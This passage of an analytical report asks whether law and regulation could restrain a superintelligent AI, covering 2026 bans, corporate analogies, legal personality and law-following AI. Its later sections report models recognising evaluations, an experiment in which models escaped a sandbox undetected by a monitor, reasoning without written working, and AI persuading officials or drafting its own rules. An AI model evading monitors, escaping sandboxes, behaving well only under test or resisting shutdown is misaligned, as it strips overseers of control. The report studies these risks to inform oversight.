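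Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry sets its own safety standards by how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it doesn't answer the worry about China. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls the ban a "profound mistake" because it would also delay medical and scientific advances. That delay would occur even if every country joined.

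The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Its prospects were poor when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Democrats won both in November, but Trump could veto it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which he thinks some Republicans might support.

British lawmakers have proposed a ban too. One of them argued that a superintelligence developed "within the UK's borders" would be a rogue power inside the country's data centres, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A British ban could keep such data centres out of Britain, but it could not keep out the consequences of a disaster that began elsewhere. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, is therefore working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

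### Talks between governments

The widest agreement of 2026 favours lighter regulation. On 2 September the members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, backed the American-led AI Prosperity Compact. The compact favours existing regulators over new ones for AI (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). Its objectives are "voluntarily supported" by companies and research institutions, according to the official text (G20, 2026). Three weeks later, Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, while heads of technology companies were urging the UN to act (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

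Trump has been more open to direct talks with China. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

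An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The talks also weaken the claim that China would never discuss restraint, but they don't yet show that either government would give up anything to achieve it, and neither has accepted inspections. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors would probably have to begin by counting chips and visiting data centres, because satellites can't detect algorithms.

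Britain wants something broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
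- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact is still a proposal, and Britain would need support from many of the governments that had just endorsed the American approach. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but did not say the compact would require them to.

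Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm results have weakened Trump's resistance. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three safety organisations have urged EU leaders to support it.

None of these initiatives yet obliges a government to stop a training run or a company to open its data centre to foreign inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a formal treaty, but it lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies and exempts national security. The rules that bind developers today come from individual countries and the EU. A Chinese developer must obey Chinese law at home and the EU's AI Act if it sells in Europe, and American export controls limit the chips it can lawfully buy. No international rule prohibits Chinese or American developers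 from building a superintelligence.

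## How far does the comparison between corporations and superintelligence hold?

Evidence about corporations applies to a superintelligence acting for itself only to the extent that the two are alike, and some writers think they are very alike.

### Corporations as superintelligent machines

In The Observer's *Worried about super-intelligent machines?*, the columnist John Naughton argued that superintelligent machines already dominate the world in the form of corporations. He said corporations are immensely rich, outlive humans, will do whatever it takes to increase shareholder value, and employ staff whose collective IQ dwarfs that of ordinary people and often of governments. He credited the idea to the political theorist David Runciman in The Observer's *Forget Zuckerberg and Cook’s hypocrisy* (2021). Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013) had made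 a more balanced case, arguing that profit-seeking firms have added a lot of value to the world but also cause serious harm and are very good at getting what they need.

People who accept the comparison draw opposite conclusions. Critics of big business conclude that corporations are the real danger. Optimists reply that the world has benefited from corporations, so it should benefit from AI. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on AI alignment, rejects both arguments. It argues that superintelligence is not harmless just because it has a loose precedent, and that calling corporations the real danger changes the subject unless one has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

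Some critics of corporate power also address the dangers of AI itself. Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026) calls for confronting corporate power as well as for better AI safety, monitoring and independent oversight. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, describes superintelligence as an "accountability sink", something that absorbs blame so that no person has to take it. Houser argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, for example, people focused on the agent's supposed autonomy rather than the company's lax security. That is a fair complaint about the incident, but the danger from superintelligence could be real even if discussing it suits AI companies.

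### Bostrom's three forms

Whether a corporation counts as a superintelligence depends on which kind one means. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three he distinguished:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that they can split up.
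- A quality superintelligence can do thinking that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do thinking that other animals cannot.

Corporations most closely resemble a collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

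Arbital makes a similar argument about tasks that people cannot divide. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Arbital argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

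A simple model shows why extra people help so little. Suppose people's ideas have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company asks each employee for one idea and uses the best. With 100 people, the best idea will score about 125 on average. With 10,000 people it will score about 139, and with all eight billion people alive, about 164. A single mind whose typical idea scored 170 would usually produce a better idea than the best one from all of humanity.

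Real companies would do worse than the model, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers may not recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first took one of its best moves for a mistake, so a committee would probably have rejected it.

One reader of AISafety.info objected that many human-level minds, if organised cleverly enough, might match the depth or even the speed of a greater one. The objection has some merit, since Kasparov needed 62 moves to beat a group of opponents, most of whom he could have beaten easily one at a time. But nobody has yet organised a company that thinks faster than its people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react at once, but any cleverness the organisation adds must come from procedures it worked out months or years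 earlier.

The objection matters more for AI. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be a collective superintelligence, so it might have some of the coordination problems of a large company, though probably fewer, because copies of a digital mind could share goals and perhaps memories. Computer components also run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, but this does not mean an AI would think that much faster than a person.

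### What a regulator can get hold of

A regulator also needs to know what it can threaten or take away, and here the two differ even more.

| | Corporation | Superintelligence acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A registered legal person that others can sue | None, so a court must look for a developer, owner or user |
| Assets | Property and bank accounts in its own name | Owns nothing in law, but might control other people's money and computers |
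| Staff | Managers who can go to prison and employees who can report crimes | Might use copies of itself or other AIs |
| Speed | No faster than its people on a task they cannot divide | Possibly far faster than any human |
| Copying | Has to hire and train each new worker | Can copy itself wherever it finds suitable hardware |
| Internal disagreement | Factions, private ambitions and consciences | Perhaps very little between copies with the same goals |
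| Need for human cooperation | Needs workers, customers, suppliers and investors | Needs chips and electricity, and people only until machines can provide them |
| Means of influencing lawmakers | Money, jobs, expertise and the threat to leave | Expertise and persuasion, but money and jobs only through people or companies |

Corporations depend on people who have their own reasons to obey the law. Arbital notes that an executive who fears personal liability may give up some of the company's profit. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. Even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

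Employees can also expose a company's secrets. Suppose 1,000 people know that a company is breaking the law, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 63%. If AI agents replace all but ten of them, the chance that a human reports it falls to about 1%.

AI agents might report illegal orders themselves. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often expect subordinates to question or override illegal orders, and that developers can design AI systems to refuse some commands. But if one copy of a model kept quiet, the others probably would too, so a thousand copies would not provide a thousand independent chances of a report. Customers may also prefer obedient systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that market demand could lead to more "AI henchmen",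 systems that serve whoever directs them regardless of the law.

A company could lose many of its human restraints before any AI acted for itself. The questioner in the forum discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* worries about an "AI-infused mega-corporation". Such a company would still have a legal identity, bank accounts and directors, so courts could act against it. But fewer people inside it could refuse an order, leak a document or resign.

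Governments could change in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human needs largely because they depend on human participation, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. If AI did that work, the state would have less reason to serve people's needs. An agency that replaced its inspectors with AI might be better able to keep up with a superintelligence, but it would have fewer officials who could object if a minister told the agency to ignore violations.

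### "Corporations already escape regulation, so a superintelligence surely would"

This argument assumes that corporations do escape, and that they do so through advantages a superintelligence would share.

Corporations escape regulation only some of the time. Most of the lobbying campaigns that Baumgartner and colleagues followed failed to change policy, and courts and regulators have made companies such as Meta and Boeing pay large sums, though often years after the harm.

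A superintelligence would have some of the same advantages as a corporation. It would know more than its regulator, and it could write detailed objections to a draft rule at almost no cost. It might also avoid the free-riding that Olson described, because a million copies of an AI with a common goal would have no reason to leave the lobbying to each other.

A superintelligent AI could not use a corporation's other advantages so easily. A company can offer jobs in a politician's district, hire officials when they leave government and challenge a rule in court. Officials can also meet its lobbyists openly because lobbying is legal. If officials discovered that an escaped AI was behind a campaign, they would have good reason to oppose whatever it wanted, so the AI would have to hide its role or work through people and companies.

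The argument is weak, but its conclusion may still be true. A superintelligence might escape regulation by breaking into the regulator's computers or copying itself abroad. How likely that is depends on what AI systems can do and how well people secure them, and we can learn little about either from the history of corporate lobbying.

### "Corporations are restrained, so a superintelligence would be"

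The argument that law could restrain a superintelligence because it restrains companies fails wherever the law works through people whom a superintelligence would not need. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, explains that penalties on companies are meant to influence their human managers. A fine would deter an AI only if it were programmed to seek economic gain or needed the money for some other goal.

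Other actors of similar strength also constrain corporations. Arbital points out that a corporation faces rival companies, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of humans who think at the same speed. If a corporation defies a court, its bank and suppliers may still obey the court. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might not depend on anyone who could be pressed to stop it. Several competing superintelligences might restrain one another, but not necessarily in ways that benefit humans.

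However, Arbital compares corporations with a particularly dangerous AI, a "paperclip maximizer" whose goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. This AI may improve itself so quickly that a two-month lead over other projects becomes decisive. If AI improved more slowly or had less extreme goals, more of the evidence from corporations would apply.

Some restraints on companies work even if nobody inside fears punishment. For example, officials can stop a factory's presses by cutting off its electricity, even if every manager is willing to go to prison. Chesterman notes that a state can similarly recall an AI product or revoke a licence without treating the AI as a person. But in *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to enforce them. A true superintelligence might predict and block any attempt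 to limit it, or manipulate people into helping it.

### How law made companies into persons

Law has dealt with powerful artificial persons for centuries. Chesterman traces the legal personality of corporations from medieval guilds and church institutions to seventeenth-century joint-stock companies. Scholars have explained it in several ways. Under the aggregate theory, a corporation is just a convenient name for people who have agreed to act together. Under the fiction and concession theories, it exists because the state says so. The US Supreme Court took that view in 1819, when it called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". Realists think corporations have interests and identities of their own.

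Naughton describes corporations as machines with their own goals, which is close to the realist theory of corporate personality. According to Chesterman, legislators and judges have mostly preferred to treat legal personality as something the state grants. This implies that the state can set conditions on it or take it away.

Britain eventually restrained the East India Company. In The Observer's *We already know what it’s like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, Naughton dates corporations to about 1600, the year the company received its charter. The company went on to rule much of India, and by 1803 its private army was larger than the British Army. Parliament began to regulate the company seriously in 1773, ended its rule in 1858 and dissolved it in 1874.

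A state can subdue a very powerful corporation, but Parliament took 85 years to end the East India Company's rule, and many of its members owned shares in the company. Parliament also never had to defeat the company's army. The company's directors lived in London, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. A government might have neither source of leverage over a superintelligence.

Governments once controlled who could form a corporation by requiring a charter or a special law. They gave up some of that control in the twentieth century, when granting legal personality became a formality. Chesterman writes that the corporate form was created to limit risk but now protects power.

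### What legal personality for AI would add or cost

A legislature could make an AI a legal person, like a corporation. India has given legal personality to temples and New Zealand to a river, with humans acting on their behalf. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of AI experts objected in an open letter.

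Chesterman thinks most states could grant AI legal personality, but that none should do so now. A corporation consists of people whose decisions a court can usually trace, while an AI may be opaque even to its makers. Legal personality would also let those makers shift blame to the AI. Suppose a driverless car with $100,000 in assets causes $10 million of harm, and the law holds only the car liable. Its victims bear $9.9 million of the loss, and the manufacturer pays nothing more. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make a company's owners pay, but only in limited circumstances.

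Making an AI a defendant would not settle how to judge it either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, a concept that courts cannot straightforwardly apply to AI. Courts have convicted corporations of crimes, but a corporation is run by people, and courts can look for intent in them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a form of legal personality meant to avoid some of these problems. It begins with how hard it is to identify which AI did something. In its example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults AIs from other companies. Together, these AIs end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of them no longer exist and nobody can tell which was responsible.

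Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans own. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which would let officials trace it to the owners. The A-corp could also own the money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue their goals. The AIs would then have something to lose from a lawsuit, and a reason to keep out any AI that might waste or steal the company's resources. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving those whose AIs work towards consistent goals.

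An A-corp would give an AI a reason to obey the law that does not depend on human managers, but only to the extent that the AI needs lawful property. If an A-corp owns $2 million and a crime would be worth $5 million to its AIs, the certainty of losing the $2 million will not deter them. A superintelligence that could steal computing power, or persuade someone to provide it, might have little use for an A-corp. A-corps therefore seem better suited to ordinary AI agents.

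Legal personality might also give AIs political influence that they now lack. If A-corps had the same right to spend on elections as other American corporations, their AIs could fund a super PAC. A legislature could try to withhold that right, since legal persons need not all have the same rights, but an A-corp's human owners might argue in court that the Constitution protects their company's spending.

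Chesterman also considers reserving legal personality for humans and their institutions, banning self-aware or self-replicating machines, and creating an international charter so that countries do not adopt conflicting rules. The option closest to present law would let an AI act for a human in limited fields but never in its own name. Today, for example, the law treats a trading program's bad deal as its user's. That approach keeps a person or company responsible, but it gives a court no additional power over an AI that its user can no longer control.

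In 2020 Chesterman suggested, as a thought experiment, that including AI systems in the legal order through legal personality might encourage a later superintelligence to adopt values compatible with human ones. This might not work, because someone who gains rights under a legal system may respect that system or may use the rights to gain more power.

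## Could law restrain a superintelligent AI that acts for itself?

Law works on people because they can understand a rule and usually have some reason to follow it. A superintelligence could understand any statute, but it is much less clear that it would have a reason to obey one. It might also be helping to write the statutes.

### Subject, user and maker of law

Kolt describes three legal roles for AI agents, partly by imagining a startup whose founder uses agents in place of staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. Any of them could break the law without being told to. The forecasting agent, for example, might exaggerate the company's prospects so much that the forecast amounted to fraud. In practice the agents are subjects of law, even though a court would have to look for a human to hold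 responsible.

The same agents would also use the law. They might buy data under a contract, license a patent or want to sue a supplier. No court would hear a case an AI brought in its own name, but AI agents can already use websites to hire people for tasks in the physical world, and Kolt suggests they could get human help with lawsuits too.

AI can also make and enforce law. It already drafts statutes and interprets contracts, and some American federal judges have used it for research or to help write opinions. A government agency could use AI agents to look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines, and might later let them decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

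### Why anyone obeys

The English jurist John Austin argued in 1832 that a law is a command from a sovereign who can and will punish disobedience. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. Becker's deterrence formula describes how such a man would decide whether to break the law.

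H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, thought this left out much of what makes a legal system work. He said people also take an "internal point of view", using rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road, with no camera in sight, is probably taking this view. The driver need not think the rule is morally right.

Officials could try to sanction AI agents by disabling, modifying or deleting them, confiscating the assets they control, or barring them from certain activities. Kolt gives three reasons why this may not work.

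Developers and users may not want an AI to have a built-in means of punishment, such as a shutdown mechanism, because they could lose money whenever an official used it. This is the easiest problem to solve, because a legislature can order developers to include the mechanism and punish those who don't.

It may also be impossible to disable an AI that is more capable than the people trying to disable it. A law can require a shutdown mechanism, but the mechanism will not work if the AI has learned to get around it.

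Finally, the threat of punishment may not deter the AI. Prison frightens nearly everyone because people want broadly similar things, such as freedom and time with their families, but an AI might want very different things. Deletion might matter little to a system with thousands of copies elsewhere. If the AI did care about surviving, the threat of deletion would give it a reason to obey, but also a reason to make sure nobody could delete it.

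Holmes's bad man accepts his punishment when caught. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher David Luban's distinction between him and a "very bad man", who refuses to pay the fine and obstructs anyone who tries to collect it. States can handle a few very bad men because police officers outnumber them, but a superintelligence with similar attitudes might be stronger than the police.

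### Building obedience in

If threats are unreliable, the alternative is to build an AI that obeys the law without them. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and principles. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* sets out three ways to do it. Developers can train a system to comply with the law itself. They can teach it to interpret unclear instructions the way judges interpret statutes. They can also borrow legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must ask the employer for clarification.

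O'Keefe and colleagues develop the idea of compliance furthest. They want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such a law-following AI would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could find out. An AI henchman would obey the law only when getting caught would hurt its boss more than the crime would help.

The proposal concentrates on the most important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and on the most dangerous uses of AI, above all in government. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state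 may be immune. The best protection is therefore an AI that would refuse to forge the note.

The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* finds a parallel in Spain's category of entities without legal personality. Because a duty on an AI has no effect by itself, O'Keefe and colleagues would hold people liable for using AI henchmen and, in the riskiest settings, require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may use it. They also consider technical barriers that would keep henchmen off large computing systems.

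All these measures act on developers, users and the owners of data centres, so under the proposal the regulator would do most of its work while it still has power over them. A government would not have to overpower a superintelligence if it had made the developer build one that obeys.

Parts of this already seem feasible. Current models can read and reason about statutes, so nobody has to translate the law into computer code. Kolt reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the law can improve its behaviour in some tests. However, developers' rules for their models do not always give the law priority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, does not include obeying the law among its absolute limits. Dario Amodei has said that every AI's constitution could in principle be required to start with the same section, which would take precedence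 over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be the law.

A national regulator would then have to decide which country's law the AI should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several candidates, including the law where the servers are, where the developer or user is, and where the affected people live. Suppose an American company's agent runs on servers in Ireland and helps a user in Singapore write about a politician in India. The defamation laws of all four countries could apply, and they differ. A company can wait a week for its lawyers to answer such a question, but an agent may face one thousands of times a day.

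### Keeping to the letter

An AI that obeyed every law could still do a lot of harm. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. He expected it to find loopholes, including some that people would never notice because they were beyond human understanding. Human tax advisers already search for loopholes, and legislatures close the ones they discover, but a superintelligence might find them faster than any legislature could pass amendments.

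An AI with Hart's internal point of view might respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. But Kolt doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI, or how to distinguish it from one that only behaves as if it had that attitude. AI systems often find shortcuts that let them score well on a measure without achieving its purpose, and a measure of respect for the law could have the same weakness.

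Many laws also assume a human defendant. Some require intent, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Legislators could write new versions of these laws for machines, with standards such as that of a "reasonable robot". Alternatively, developers could design AI to avoid any act that would be illegal if a human did it, which would save legislators from rewriting the whole legal code.

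Neither solution deals with acts that are harmless when one person does them but dangerous at the speed and scale of AI. Anyone may move their savings to another bank. If ten million agents did so for their users within a minute, the bank could fail before its supervisor could respond, even though each agent had acted legally and even prudently.

The law also leaves many routes to power open. It is legal to buy companies, win arguments or become the adviser every minister relies on, and a superintelligence could do all of this through willing humans. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* therefore calls legal compliance a "lower bound" that other safety measures have to supplement.

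An AI that follows the law is also only as good as the law. The case for building one relies heavily on the legitimacy of rules that democracies make in public. In a dictatorship, the same AI would faithfully enforce censorship. An ambitious government in a democracy could change the law first and give the orders afterwards. But it would have to act openly and leave opponents time to go to court, which gives a law-following AI a real advantage over one that would carry out a secret illegal order.

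### Tests that a model may recognise

An agency that required AI to follow the law would have to check whether it did. The obvious method is to put a model in situations where breaking the law would help it succeed, and count how often it breaks the law. Kolt points out that a superintelligent agent might avoid blatant violations in these tests while committing others that humans could not detect. It might also follow the law only because it knew it was being tested.

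In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model that considers this possibility has not necessarily concluded that it is being tested, and it may not behave any differently.

Anthropic's audits of the same model looked for such a change. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored the results. The judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

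How much this matters to a regulator depends on how often awareness improves behaviour. Suppose a model would break the law in 5% of real situations, and an agency licenses any model that completes 100 tests without a violation. If the model behaves the same way in tests, its chance of getting a licence is about 0.6%. If it notices 43% of the tests and always behaves well in those, its chance rises to about 6%. If it notices 96%, its chance is 82%, and the agency would need about 2,300 tests to reduce that to 1%.

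An agency could rely less on tests and require developers to monitor agents while they work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

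In one experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly defended version, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all of them. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off in these runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

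Monitoring still works fairly well on today's agents, particularly when misconduct takes many steps. A superintelligence might need fewer steps, or do more of its planning without writing it down. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra can already solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Among the models AISI had tested, the previous best was about six minutes.

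### Persuading voters and officials

An AI whose goals conflicted with a law might find it easier to change the law than to break it. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how well current models could do this.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers because people gave up money.

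In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more secretive method in an experiment with 3,160 participants. Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

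Together, the two studies suggest that people should worry less about subtle manipulation and more about good arguments from a tireless advocate. That is somewhat reassuring, because a legislature can require labels on open persuasion and officials can decline to take part. But a small hidden effect could still decide a close referendum if the same chatbot talked to most of the electorate. Neither experiment tested a superintelligence or showed how a minister with expert staff would respond.

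An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), helps explain why the arguments work. Among nearly 77,000 British participants, models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Officials who work on AI rules may be vulnerable to this kind of persuasion. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies winning arguments in much the same way, with statistics that nobody in the room could check.

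### AI in comments and official drafts

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that AI could take part in lawmaking unnoticed. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. People he asked to tell them apart from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government, which removed the AI-written comments.

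In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by the language model GPT-3. Legislators answered 17% of the human-written emails and 15% of the AI-written ones. GPT-3 is primitive by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably close that gap.

The fake comments on net neutrality probably changed little, and a flood of AI-written letters might also change little. Detailed objections are a bigger problem, because an agency cannot safely ignore them. Suppose AI raises the number of serious objections to a draft from 50 to 5,000, and an official needs two hours to answer each. Answering them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, so the agency would almost certainly need AI to read them. The same tools would let a consumer group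 write objections as good as a large company's, which might reduce the industry's advantage.

Governments are also turning to AI to write rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it told colleagues only afterwards. Kolt cites two larger plans. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write national laws, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to draft regulations.

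In one case, AI has already helped write rules for itself. Several Claude models co-wrote Claude's constitution and, according to Anthropic, often supplied first drafts. Anthropic invited them to contribute, and its staff decided what to keep.

### Influence without a lobbyist

To capture a regulator, a company needs something to trade, such as campaign money, jobs or information. An AI that drafts a regulation needs none of these, because the official has asked for its help. Its influence would not appear in a lobbying register or an official's diary, and nobody would have to be corrupt or even aware of it. The closest human parallel is cultural capture, in which officials come to see problems as the industry does.

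Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would probably miss this kind of influence, because the test requires intent and a model might favour lenient rules for AI merely because of an accident in its training. If a developer deliberately trained its model to favour lenient rules, that would be ordinary corporate capture using a more effective tool.

The influence could also spread much further than a lobbyist's. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture" because a few companies make the models on which most agents run. Suppose one official drafts a rule, another reviews it and a judge later examines it, and each has a 10% chance of missing a certain loophole. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same model and miss the loophole whenever it does, the chance is one in ten. Governments in different countries could make the same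 mistake for the same reason.

Legal alignment then becomes circular, because it would restrain AI by making it follow laws that AI was helping to write. An AI could obey every rule and still escape restraint if it had helped weaken the rules beforehand. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, which would make it easier for AI agents to move money.

An AI that drafts the laws governing it does not fully control them as long as humans can refuse a draft. Legislatures have always relied on experts with interests of their own, and they manage this partly by asking rival experts. A government could have a different company's model check each draft, or have people write the rules that apply to AI. It could also use an older, weaker model for the drafting, since writing a good statute does not require superintelligence. These precautions would work only if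 officials had the time and knowledge to disagree with what they read. Officials would also need to know beforehand that an AI had written the draft, unlike a council that learns only after passing a law that ChatGPT wrote it.

Law made at machine speed could also fail as law, because people cannot follow rules that change every hour or rest on reasoning they cannot understand. AI enforcement might go too far by catching every minor violation. Kolt fears that such "perfect enforcement" would leave no room for civil disobedience, and that people who challenge an unjust law could be punished before a court hears their case. A government might accept these problems to keep up with a superintelligence, but its citizens would then be subject to the same AI-run legal system.

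### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control even if no AI ever broke a law or tried to seize power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments replace officials because it is faster. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, and those who hold back fall behind competitors. Economies, cultures and states then gradually lose a reason to serve people, because they no longer need people to run them.

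The changes can reinforce one another. A company that earns more by using AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI. Courts and agencies then need AI to handle the growing number of contracts and disputes between machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the legal system could become "incomprehensible to humans", who would no longer be able to take part in it. People would still have legal rights but would depend on AI to find out what those rights were.

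Oil states offer some evidence for this mechanism. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many are less accountable to them. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, because it already had strong institutions and decided early how to control the money. This suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on what a country does before the new income arrives.

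The argument is weakest on why nobody would stop the process. People can still vote when they stop working, as pensioners do, and the hostility to data centres in 2026 shows that voters can organise against AI. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. Voters may also find it hard to object to any single step, because each one brings cheaper goods or shorter queues. This danger is hard to regulate because there may be no violation to punish and no clear point at which to act.

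### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread through society about as slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals and banks have to test new tools, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, so abilities that appear quickly in a laboratory would take much longer to change the world.

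Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. An AI cannot run a power station unless someone connects it to the controls. Companies can limit each system's permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other dangerous machinery. None of these measures requires the AI to respect the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI, which would keep them in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

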